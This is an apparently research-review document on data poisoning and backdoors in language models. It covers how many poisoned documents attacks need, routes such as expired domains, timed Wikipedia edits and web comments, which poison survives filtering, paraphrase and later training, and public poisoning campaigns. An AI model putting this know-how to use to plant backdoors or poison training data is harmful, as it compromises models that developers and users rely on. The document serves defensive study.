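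A defender may still be able to learn what a dataset as a whole would teach a model. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, study data that passes on a trait readers can't find in the text. Their method, SALVE, searches for a readable prompt that describes the effect of training on the data. In the standard experimental setting, it reliably produced prompts that described the hidden trait, and it sometimes did so even when training on the data failed to pass the trait on. A developer warned this way could reject the whole dataset without finding the responsible examples.

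## Whether success depends on the number or the share of poisoned documents

Suppose an attack works when a corpus of 12 billion tokens contains 250 poisoned documents. Under the *count hypothesis*, about 250 documents are also enough to poison a corpus of 260 billion tokens. Under the *share hypothesis*, the attacker has to supply the same share of the larger corpus, which is about 5,400 documents.

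The difference grows with the model, because developers train larger models on more text. A common rule is 20 tokens per parameter. If the share hypothesis is right, a model ten times as large takes ten times as much poison. If the count hypothesis is right, the attacker's task stays the same while the web offers more places to plant documents. The truth could also lie in between. If the required count $k$ grows with the amount of clean data $n$ as

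$$k\propto n^{\alpha},$$

then $\alpha=0$ is the count hypothesis and $\alpha=1$ the share hypothesis.

### Early results on model size

The first experiments on scale varied the size of the model while keeping the data fixed. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) tested 100 poisoned samples on models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters. The model with 3 billion parameters made more than twice as many of the intended errors as the smallest model.

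Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, at most 2% of them harmful. One kind of poison was fluent, hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden, with no trigger. Larger models generally picked up more of this bias and also learned more readily to comply with harmful requests. They tended to be more susceptible to a backdoor that made models write insecure code, too, but this trend wasn't statistically significant. In the Gemma-2 family, however, larger models were less affected.

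All the training sets had 5,000 examples, so doubling the number of poisoned examples also doubled their share. The results suggest that larger models learn more from the same poison, but they can't show whether adding clean data would cancel this effect.

### 250 documents at four model sizes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) also varied the amount of clean data in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on 20 tokens per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as many tokens. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations, 72 in total.

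Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The backdoor works if the model writes gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured the perplexity of the model's output and considered the attack successful if the trigger raised it by more than 50.

With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed at every size. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model the successful share was

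$$\frac{250\times1{,}680}{260\text{ billion}}=\frac{420{,}000}{260\text{ billion}}\approx0.00016\%.$$

The same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data. Earlier pretraining experiments had assumed that an attacker controls 0.1% of the data, or about 155,000 such documents for the largest model. Getting even 250 into a corpus may take a lot of work. According to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), an attacker might have to post on 100,000 to 1 million web pages to do so.

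Comparing a small model with a large one changes both the model and the amount of data, and the two effects could cancel out. The extra runs with the smallest model help to separate them. Graphs published by Anthropic, one of the organisations behind the study, show that this model learned the backdoor after seeing roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whether it trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. The amount of clean data made little difference by itself over that fourfold range.

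Souly and colleagues tried only three poison counts, so their final results are consistent with some growth in the number of poisoned documents required. The outcomes would have looked the same if the requirement had risen from just over 100 documents at the smallest model size to 250 at the largest, which corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 0.3 over a 22-fold increase in data. The learning curves make such growth unlikely, though, because the two largest models began to learn the backdoor after only 100 to 125 documents.

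### The same pattern with other backdoors

Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They resumed training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the poison share from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had trained on. When the poison was concentrated in a few batches, the attack needed more poisoned samples to succeed, perhaps because the model then took fewer training steps on poisoned data.

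In fine-tuning, they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an assistant model, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 samples had little effect on the number of poisoned samples required. They summarized the success rate by the formula

$$\text{success}\approx0.86\,n^{-0.86^{k}},$$

where $n$ is the size of the whole training set and $k$ the poison count. For a success rate of 80%, this gives about 30 poisoned samples out of 1,000 and 34 out of 100,000. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas might fit their data equally well.

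Training settings mattered more than dataset size. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages with over 80% success took 50 to 90 poisoned samples, whether the training set had 1,000 or 100,000 samples. With 1,000 samples, raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, from the lowest value tested to the highest cut the number of poisoned samples needed from 90 to 20.

The order of the data mattered too. When all the poison came at the beginning of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 further clean samples brought the success rate close to zero. The German backdoor in the half-trained model also weakened over at least 1,700 further steps on clean text, but slowly and at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. When the poison came at the end of fine-tuning, the attack needed more poison after 10,000 clean samples than after 1,000. The finding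 that the required number of poisoned documents is nearly constant therefore applies to poison scattered through the whole training run, which is the most plausible case for text from the web.

### How far this applies to natural text

The poison in the main experiment fails almost any test of natural text, because long runs of random tokens aren't fluent or true. A perplexity filter could easily find them. The behaviour the model has to learn is also unusually simple, since it only has to stop writing sensibly. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. The German backdoor is closer to natural text because the trigger is followed by a machine translation, but an English document that suddenly changes language still looks odd.

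Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, used documents that read like ordinary technical writing. Each stated that a certain trigger calls for a certain command, which downloads and runs an attacker's script. They trained models on 100 billion tokens and then turned them into assistants that operate a computer. When 0.1% of the training data was poisoned and the trigger was an ordinary file path, the 600-million-parameter model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 13% of prompts, and the 4-billion-parameter model did so for 93%. Since all the models trained on the same amount of text, this supports the earlier finding that larger models are easier to poison.

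Success was much lower with a rare string as the trigger, and it depended on the amount of poison. Success on the largest model was 20.0% at a poison share of 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%. The 0.0005% share was 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, though with a similar number of tokens in total. These figures include the effect of later training on clean data, unlike those from the gibberish experiment. They also don't show whether success depends on the count or the share, because the two always change together in a corpus of fixed size.

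Other fluent poison has required thousands of documents. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), it typically took 2,000 to 10,000 synthetic documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, to make a model accept a false fact, and implausible facts took more. Repeating a few documents worked less well than using many different ones. For one implausible fact, a measure of the model's belief was 80% with 40,000 different documents, but 50% with 2,000 documents repeated to keep the total amount of training the same. Needing several thousand documents is still compatible with the count hypothesis, as long as that number doesn't grow with the corpus.

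### A preference that followed the share

The clearest evidence for the share hypothesis comes from *Phantom Transfer*, the attack that hides a preference in ordinary-looking answers and uses no trigger. Draganov and colleagues instructed one language model to love a subject, such as Catholicism, and to answer general questions briefly. For instance, a model with a pro-British instruction wrote "A software intermediary" when asked to explain what an API is. The researchers then removed every answer that seemed to refer to the subject and fine-tuned another model on the rest.

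They then mixed poisoned answers with clean ones and measured how often the fine-tuned model named Catholicism when asked for its favourite things. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean samples worked as well as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, which had twice as many poisoned samples but the same share, 40%. A ceiling on the attack's strength doesn't seem to explain the equal results, because replacing the clean answers with more poisoned ones made the attack significantly stronger.

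The kind of question also mattered. The model named Catholicism more than half the time with 5,000 poisoned answers to very open-ended questions, but less than 20% of the time with the same number of poisoned answers to moderately open-ended ones. Even a reliable rule about the share of poisoned samples would therefore have to account for which samples the attacker can poison.

### Does clean data compete with the poison?

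One possible explanation is that clean data compete with a general preference but not with a rare trigger. Consider all the training samples of one kind, of which $k_c$ are poisoned and $n_c$ are clean. A model that reproduces the frequencies in its training data will behave as the attacker wants, on inputs of this kind, with probability

$$\frac{k_c}{k_c+n_c}.$$

If the relevant samples are those with a rare trigger, none of them are clean, so $n_c=0$ and the probability is 1 however large the corpus is. The attacker only needs enough samples for the model to learn the connection at all, which could be why 100 documents failed. For a general preference, every ordinary answer may count as evidence about how to respond. If so, the formula gives 40% for both the smaller mixture (2,000/5,000) and the larger one (4,000/10,000).

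The image generators poisoned with Nightshade fit this explanation, because poison for one concept competed mainly with clean images related to that concept. But for language models it is still a hypothesis, because the experiments that suggest it differ from one another in much more than the trigger.

| | Gibberish backdoor | Llama fine-tuning | Phantom Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training stage | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning |
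| Poison | Trigger, then random tokens | Harmful request with trigger, then a helpful answer | Short, ordinary answers without a trigger |
| Amount of data | 6 to 260 billion tokens | 1,000 to 100,000 samples | 5,000 or 10,000 samples |
| Measure of success | Perplexity after the trigger | Compliance with harmful requests | Naming the subject as a favourite |

The poison shares also differ, since 250 documents were never more than 0.007% of the tokens in the gibberish experiment, while the matching Phantom Transfer mixtures were 40% poison. The Phantom Transfer comparison also covers only a twofold range of dataset sizes, with one model and one subject. The training stage alone can't explain the disagreement, because the number of poisoned samples also determined success when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama.

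### When clean data make the poison stronger

Neither hypothesis considers that clean data might help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told an 8-billion-parameter language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 lists it wrote contained no German. When they fine-tuned the original model on these lists alone, it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction, the fine-tuned model answered in German to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps as on the mixture had no such effect.

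The share mattered too but, contrary to the share hypothesis, a higher share did not always increase success. With 30,000 lists in total, success peaked at 59% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and was zero when all of them were.

In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the number task always appear together, so the data don't determine which of them goes with German. Clean lists without the name rule out the task. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean samples, the fraction of the trait that the fine-tuned model shows after the trigger is

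$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}.$$

Here $q$, between 0 and 1, measures how similar the clean samples are to the poisoned ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ reflect how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values $a=50$, $c=1{,}500$ and $q=1$, 5,000 poisoned samples give $L\approx0.03$ on their own and $L\approx0.76$ with 100,000 clean samples. No amount of clean data can raise $L$ above $1/(1+c/n_p)$, which is about 0.77 for 5,000 poisoned samples and 0.06 for 100.

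In this model, the number of poisoned documents limits how strong the attack can be, and similar clean data bring it closer to that limit. The experimental results are broadly consistent with this. With 100,000 clean lists, the backdoor needed about 500 poisoned ones, and it disappeared when Clarke and colleagues removed the names. General instruction data used in place of the clean lists had no effect. However, when the poisoned share was so low that batches contained fewer than one poisoned sample on average, more clean data weakened the attack.

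The effect also occurs with text that would pass most checks. Clarke and colleagues used 600 answers that gave real but outdated names of American birds, again for Michael. Alone, these answers rarely made the model write as if it lived in the 19th century. When the researchers added 20,000 answers that used current bird names for other users, the model wrote that way 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael. All the language models in these tests were small and already pretrained, so it is unknown whether clean data also strengthen the effect during pretraining.

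### A theory of overall damage

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, ask how much poison worsens a model's predictions on clean text, rather than whether a backdoor works. In their pretraining runs, the relative increase in perplexity, $\Delta$, roughly followed a power of the poison share $\varepsilon$:

$$\Delta\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a},$$

where $C$ and $a$ are constants for a given model and amount of training, and $a$ is usually not a whole number.

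This is surprising because a simple argument gives $a=2$. A small share of poison moves the best parameters by a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so it rises with the square of that distance, and a tenth of the poison would raise it by a hundredth as much.

To get other exponents, Halder and colleagues analyse a linear model in which each sample carries information about only one parameter. Some clean samples have extremely large values. The chance that a value exceeds $t$ is $t^{-q}$, where a smaller $q$ means more extreme values. The learner caps large values at a level $\tau$. A higher cap preserves more of the clean information but also lets each poisoned sample do more harm. With the best cap, the damage depends on how many samples there are per parameter:

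$$\Delta\propto\varepsilon^{q/(q+2)}\ \text{(few samples)},\qquad \Delta\propto\varepsilon^{2-2/q}\ \text{(many samples)}.$$

For $q=2$, the exponents are 1/2 and 1, so dividing the poison share by 100 divides the damage by 10 in the first case and by 100 in the second.

With few samples per parameter, most parameters receive no poison. The poisoned ones, a fraction of order $\varepsilon$, have too little clean data to outweigh the poison, so each has a squared error of order $\tau^2$, and the total is of order $\varepsilon\tau^2$. With many samples per parameter, every parameter receives some poison, but clean data dilutes it. Each parameter shifts by about $\varepsilon\tau$, so the squared error is only $(\varepsilon\tau)^2$.

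The first case is only analogous to a rare trigger, which doesn't appear in clean data, and the second to a general preference. In both cases the average damage depends on the share of poisoned samples, so a fixed number of them does less average harm as the dataset grows. This is compatible with the count hypothesis for backdoors, because a backdoor can work perfectly while the model's average performance hardly changes. Simulations match the exponents for the linear model, but the extension to language models rests on assumptions that Halder and colleagues have not proved.

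### An experiment that would separate the hypotheses

To settle the question for natural text, researchers would have to vary the number of poisoned documents and the amount of clean data independently, using fluent poison and a fixed model size. The brand claims from the three-format experiment would be suitable for this test. The table shows the percentage of tokens that would be poisoned in one possible design, assuming 500 tokens per document.

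| Poisoned documents | 10 billion clean tokens | 40 billion | 160 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.00125% | 0.0003% |
| 4,000 | 0.02% | 0.005% | 0.00125% |
| 16,000 | 0.08% | 0.02% | 0.005% |

If success depends on the number of poisoned documents, it should be the same across each row. If it depends on their share, it should be the same in the three cells with a 0.005% share, even though the number of poisoned documents rises from 1,000 to 16,000. The numbers tested would have to produce intermediate success rates, because attacks that always fail or always succeed fit both patterns. Each cell would also need several training runs. Hu and colleagues had only one run per share, which is probably why their lowest share appeared to work better than one 20 times as high.

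Researchers could test the explanation about competition by training a second set of models on poison that expresses the same preference in the same style, but only after a trigger. The clean data would include similar text without the trigger. If the explanation is right, success should depend on the share of poisoned documents when the poison has no trigger, and on their number when it does. Researchers could also keep the corpus size fixed and change only how much of the clean text discusses the brands.

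Fine-tuning would allow a first test with less compute. Draganov and colleagues built a version of Phantom Transfer in which hints of Ronald Reagan in the prompt trigger the preference for Catholicism, but they tested it only with equal amounts of poisoned and clean data. Running the attack with and without the trigger, while keeping 2,000 poisoned samples and increasing the clean ones from 3,000 to 300,000, would show whether the trigger accounts for the difference.

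## From a public web page to a finished language model

Most experiments on language models put the poison straight into the training data. An attacker outside the company first has to get it there. The poisoned text has to appear on a web page, a crawler (a program that downloads pages in bulk) has to collect it, and the developer's filters have to let it through. Its effect then has to outlast the training that follows. Each step removes some of the poison, so the data pipeline limits an attacker much as a realism requirement does. But the attacker can't tell in advance which documents will get through, and therefore chooses the number of attempts, $N$, while the poison count $K$ is partly a matter of luck:

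$$\mathbb E[K]=N\cdot P(\text{placed})\cdot P(\text{collected}\mid\text{placed})\cdot P(\text{kept}\mid\text{placed and collected}).$$

### Expired domains and timed edits

Large image collections such as LAION-400M are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. To find out whether people still downloaded such collections, they bought several expired domains and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

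An attacker who owns a domain can choose any image but can't change its caption, which is stored in the dataset's list, whereas Carlini and Terzis had assumed that the attacker controlled both. Carlini and colleagues therefore searched their own copy of LAION-400M for captions that suited the attack and replaced only the images. With 1,000 images replaced (0.00025% of the dataset), a CLIP-style model assigned the target image to the wrong class in 60% of attacks.

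Wikipedia's volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, but developers train models on copies of the site that Wikipedia makes on a predictable schedule. A false edit that is online when a copy is made stays in that copy. Carlini and colleagues estimated from records of past edits that well-timed edits could have altered the copies of 6.5% of English articles. Their estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and expected bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

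The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains this way. They found none in LAION-400M. In another collection, one domain fit the pattern and belonged to a reseller whose server answered every request with an advertisement.

Both routes have fairly simple defences. A dataset's maintainers can publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all, and the maintainers of six affected datasets now do. But the check also rejects images with harmless changes. Of 2.9 million pictures from a 2018 collection that were still online, only 1.1 million matched their original hash, and many of the rest had probably just changed size or format. Wikipedia could hold each copy for a day and apply its volunteers' corrections before releasing it. This would catch about 90% of the edits that volunteers eventually revert, compared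 with 50% for a delay of five minutes.

### How many comments reach the training data

Wikipedia is only a small part of a modern training corpus. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* examines poisoning through ordinary websites, whose comment sections let strangers add text to pages they don't own. The researchers sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies most or all of the documents in several open training sets. They replaced existing comments in the stored pages with short questions and answers, then ran the pages through the software that prepared one of those sets, Dolma 3.

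The table follows 190,000 randomly chosen pages through the pipeline at the rates they measured.

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 6,460 |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 4,645 |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and the like | 28.8% | 1,338 |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% | 540 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 255 |

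The last three steps together keep 5.5% of the pages that reach them. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data is therefore

$$0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.0013,$$

or 0.13%. To expect 250 poisoned documents, the number that planted a gibberish backdoor at every model size Souly and colleagues tested, an attacker has to try about $250/0.0013\approx190{,}000$ pages.

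Most of those attempts fail because the page has no comments. An attacker who skips such pages needs only about 6,500 pages with comments. But strangers can't post in every comment section. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, 23% had a form that worked without an account. If the attacker can post only on those pages, they would need to try more than 800,000 random pages. Moderators and spam filters would raise that number further.

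The comments also averaged only 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, compared with 1,680 tokens per document in the 250-document experiment. Nobody has tested whether 250 poisoned comments of that length would plant a backdoor. In the experiment with brand preferences, the lowest share of poison was 0.001% of tokens. Reaching that share in the largest model's training data would take about 10,000 comments of 50 tokens each, which would require attempts on about 8 million pages.

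A comment's wording had little effect on whether it passed the filters, because the filters evaluate whole pages. Ordinary comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than planted ones. The researchers had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds to get more of them through, but the pass rate didn't improve significantly. One comment that passed every filter claimed that gravity doesn't exist in Australia. A developer could respond by removing comments before filtering, or by filtering them separately from the page.

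The estimate comes from a simulation. The researchers posted comments only on a private test site, where the text did reach the extracted output, and they ran one open pipeline. Commercial developers may crawl different pages and filter them differently. The poisoning attempts are also not independent. WordPress runs 85% of the pages with comments, so better protection there could block most of the poison at once.

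### Why advertisements fail

Anyone can pay to put advertisements on thousands of other people's pages, but the text of those advertisements usually doesn't reach Common Crawl's archive. Websites typically send a page with an empty slot and a script that fetches the advertisement when a browser opens the page, and Common Crawl saves pages without running their scripts. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* examined more than a million advertising slots in the archive and found that 93% were empty placeholders and none contained a text advertisement.

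A crawler that runs scripts helps the attacker only slightly more. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most ad slots filled. Three quarters of the slots held a separate frame, whose content the browser keeps apart from the page's text. Another 5.6% added text to the page, but it was suggested search topics and stray program code, none of it written by an advertiser. These tests did not cover sponsored articles or other advertisements that a site's owner places directly.

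### Rewriting removes nonsense and keeps claims

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To test how this affects poison, the researchers planted four kinds in pages that had passed all the filters, then asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

Random characters survived in 1.2% of the pages, and word-for-word repetitions of an instruction survived in 1.0%. A third kind of poison paired a trigger with a harmful answer, to teach models to comply with harmful requests when the trigger appears. The substance of the answer survived in 70% of pages, but the trigger, which the backdoor requires, survived in only 6.7%. Claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3%.

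A paraphrase is meant to keep the meaning of a text and change its form, so poison that works through its meaning can survive. If a developer trained only on rewritten text, an attacker would need about 290,000 pages to plant 250 claims, but almost 16 million to plant 250 strings of random characters. Rewriting therefore acts as a strong naturalness requirement, but it does nothing about false statements because the rewriting model was not told to check facts.

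### What survives later training

Before release, developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers, then train it on human preferences so that it favours the better of two answers. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether poison from pretraining outlasts both stages. They pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poison formatted as chats. All later training data were clean.

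Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect at the end:

- After a trigger, some models wrote gibberish in response to every prompt. This attack also persisted when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned.
- A second trigger made models repeat private instructions from earlier in the conversation. Models with more than 1 billion parameters revealed more this way than clean models did under a hand-written attack.
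- Without any trigger, models moved towards the attacker's choice in comparisons of products and facts.
- A trigger meant to make models comply with harmful requests didn't make them measurably less safe. It often made them incoherent instead, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models were too weak to learn the intended behaviour.

The third result fits poorly with the experiment on brand preferences, where the effect almost disappeared in the larger models after fine-tuning. The two studies used different models, training data and comparisons, and no experiment has isolated the cause of the discrepancy.

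Zhang and colleagues consider it realistic for an attacker to poison 0.1% of the training data. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of their corpus, so poisoning the vulnerable 6.5% of Wikipedia would poison almost 0.3% of the corpus. But this assumes an attacker reaches every vulnerable article, which Carlini and colleagues thought unlikely. Zhang and colleagues also trained their models on only about 5% of the tokens in a full run.

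Hu and colleagues poisoned pretraining so that a computer-operating assistant would issue an attacker's command. After fine-tuning and preference training, they added a third clean stage, in which the assistant practised command-line tasks and was rewarded for correct results. None of the three stages removed the backdoor. With an ordinary file path as the trigger, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.0% of prompts after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after the practice stage. With a rare string as the trigger, the figures were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%.

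The form of the poison mattered more than the later stages of training did. The success rates above are for documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose. Hu and colleagues also tried imitation chats in which an assistant followed the rule. By the end of training, these worked for only 3.2% of prompts with the file path and for none with the rare string. They tentatively suggest that later training replaces a habit of responding in a certain way, but that nothing in it corrects what the model has learned as a fact. A filter for chat-like or garbled text would therefore remove the imitation chats but leave the more effective prose documents.

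Ordinary testing wouldn't have exposed these models. They averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for clean models of the same size, and issued the command in at most 0.06% of responses when the trigger was absent. But the largest had 4 billion parameters, and the command was always the same. The training also lacked a stage that many developers now add after pretraining, which gives high-quality data more weight.

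### Poison at more than one stage

Some attackers may also be able to reach the later training stages, since developers buy or collect part of the data for those stages from outside. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, tried to make models comply with harmful requests whenever a prompt ended with a certain ordinary English sentence. The trigger reads naturally, but the poisoned examples are mislabeled. In the fine-tuning data, harmful answers replace refusals, and in the preference data, the worse answer is marked as the better one.

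Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%) was enough for a success rate of over 90% right after fine-tuning. Clean preference training then reduced the success rate to almost zero. The table shows the results for a 1.7-billion-parameter model when the preference data was also poisoned.

| Refusal examples poisoned | Preference pairs poisoned | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| up to 4% | none | 0% |
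| none | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Clean preference training evidently suppressed the backdoor without erasing it, because a little poison at the next stage brought it back. Sanderson and colleagues describe the second and third rows as two ways of using the same 1.5% poisoning budget. But the percentages refer to two different datasets, so the number of poisoned examples may differ.

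Poisoning both datasets mattered more when developers used the preferences to train a separate reward model that scored answers. Poisoning 5% of the preference pairs had almost no effect by itself, and the same was true of poisoning the refusal examples. Poisoning both succeeded on the larger models, but not on the one with 1.7 billion parameters. A developer who tests each dataset separately could therefore conclude that both are harmless.

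These results apply when one attacker uses the same trigger at both stages. When two attackers chose their own triggers without coordinating, neither one's poisoning helped the other's in this way. With both triggers in the prompt, the model behaved much as it did with the later attacker's trigger alone.

In these experiments and in those of Zhang and colleagues, clean later training worked against backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests. This may be because preference data contain many harmful requests with safe answers, which train directly against the planted behaviour. The data don't do the same for backdoors that produce gibberish after a trigger or a command tied to a file path. If this is right, a developer can't rely on general later training to remove poison whose purpose nobody has guessed.

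### Poisoning campaigns in public

In January 2026, a group launched Poison Fountain, an open attempt to poison language models. It asks website owners to hide links in their pages to a nearly endless supply of poisoned data. According to Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, the data are code with logic errors and other bugs, and the group's stated aim is to damage AI systems in general. At launch, nobody knew how many sites would join or whether developers could easily filter out the code. Landymore reports no effect on any model.

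Code with a subtle logic error can look like ordinary code, so some of it might pass a quality filter. But the group wants models to get worse at everything, which is harder to achieve than a backdoor. In the image experiments, small shares of poison reduced overall performance only moderately.

Members of the Reddit group r/poisonai posted that Donald Trump and the vice president, JD Vance, had died of rabies. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI-generated search results repeated the story as fact (Dellinger, 2026, *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*). By August the company appeared to have corrected the answer, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because its posts are clearly satire.

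Companies use the same opening to sell products. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) describes how peptide sellers flooded a Reddit forum on self-experimentation with posts meant to influence ChatGPT and Google's AI search.

An AI search tool can give a false answer even if nobody has poisoned its model's training. The tool fetches pages when a user asks a question, and a finished model summarizes them. The model's parameters stay the same, and the false answer can disappear as soon as the tool stops fetching the page. The timing of the rabies story also suggests live search. The posts dated Trump's death to 7 June, and Dellinger described the search result on 25 June, 18 days later. Developers normally need far longer to collect new data, train a model on them and release it.

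The same posts could still enter the training data of later models. To show that the posts had changed a model, a tester would have to get the false answer from it with web search switched off, and fail to get that answer from a comparable model trained without the posts. None of the reports on Poison Fountain or the Reddit posts describes such a test, so neither campaign has been shown to affect a deployed model's training. The absence of reports is weaker evidence against secret attacks, because a backdoored model behaves normally until somebody enters the trigger.
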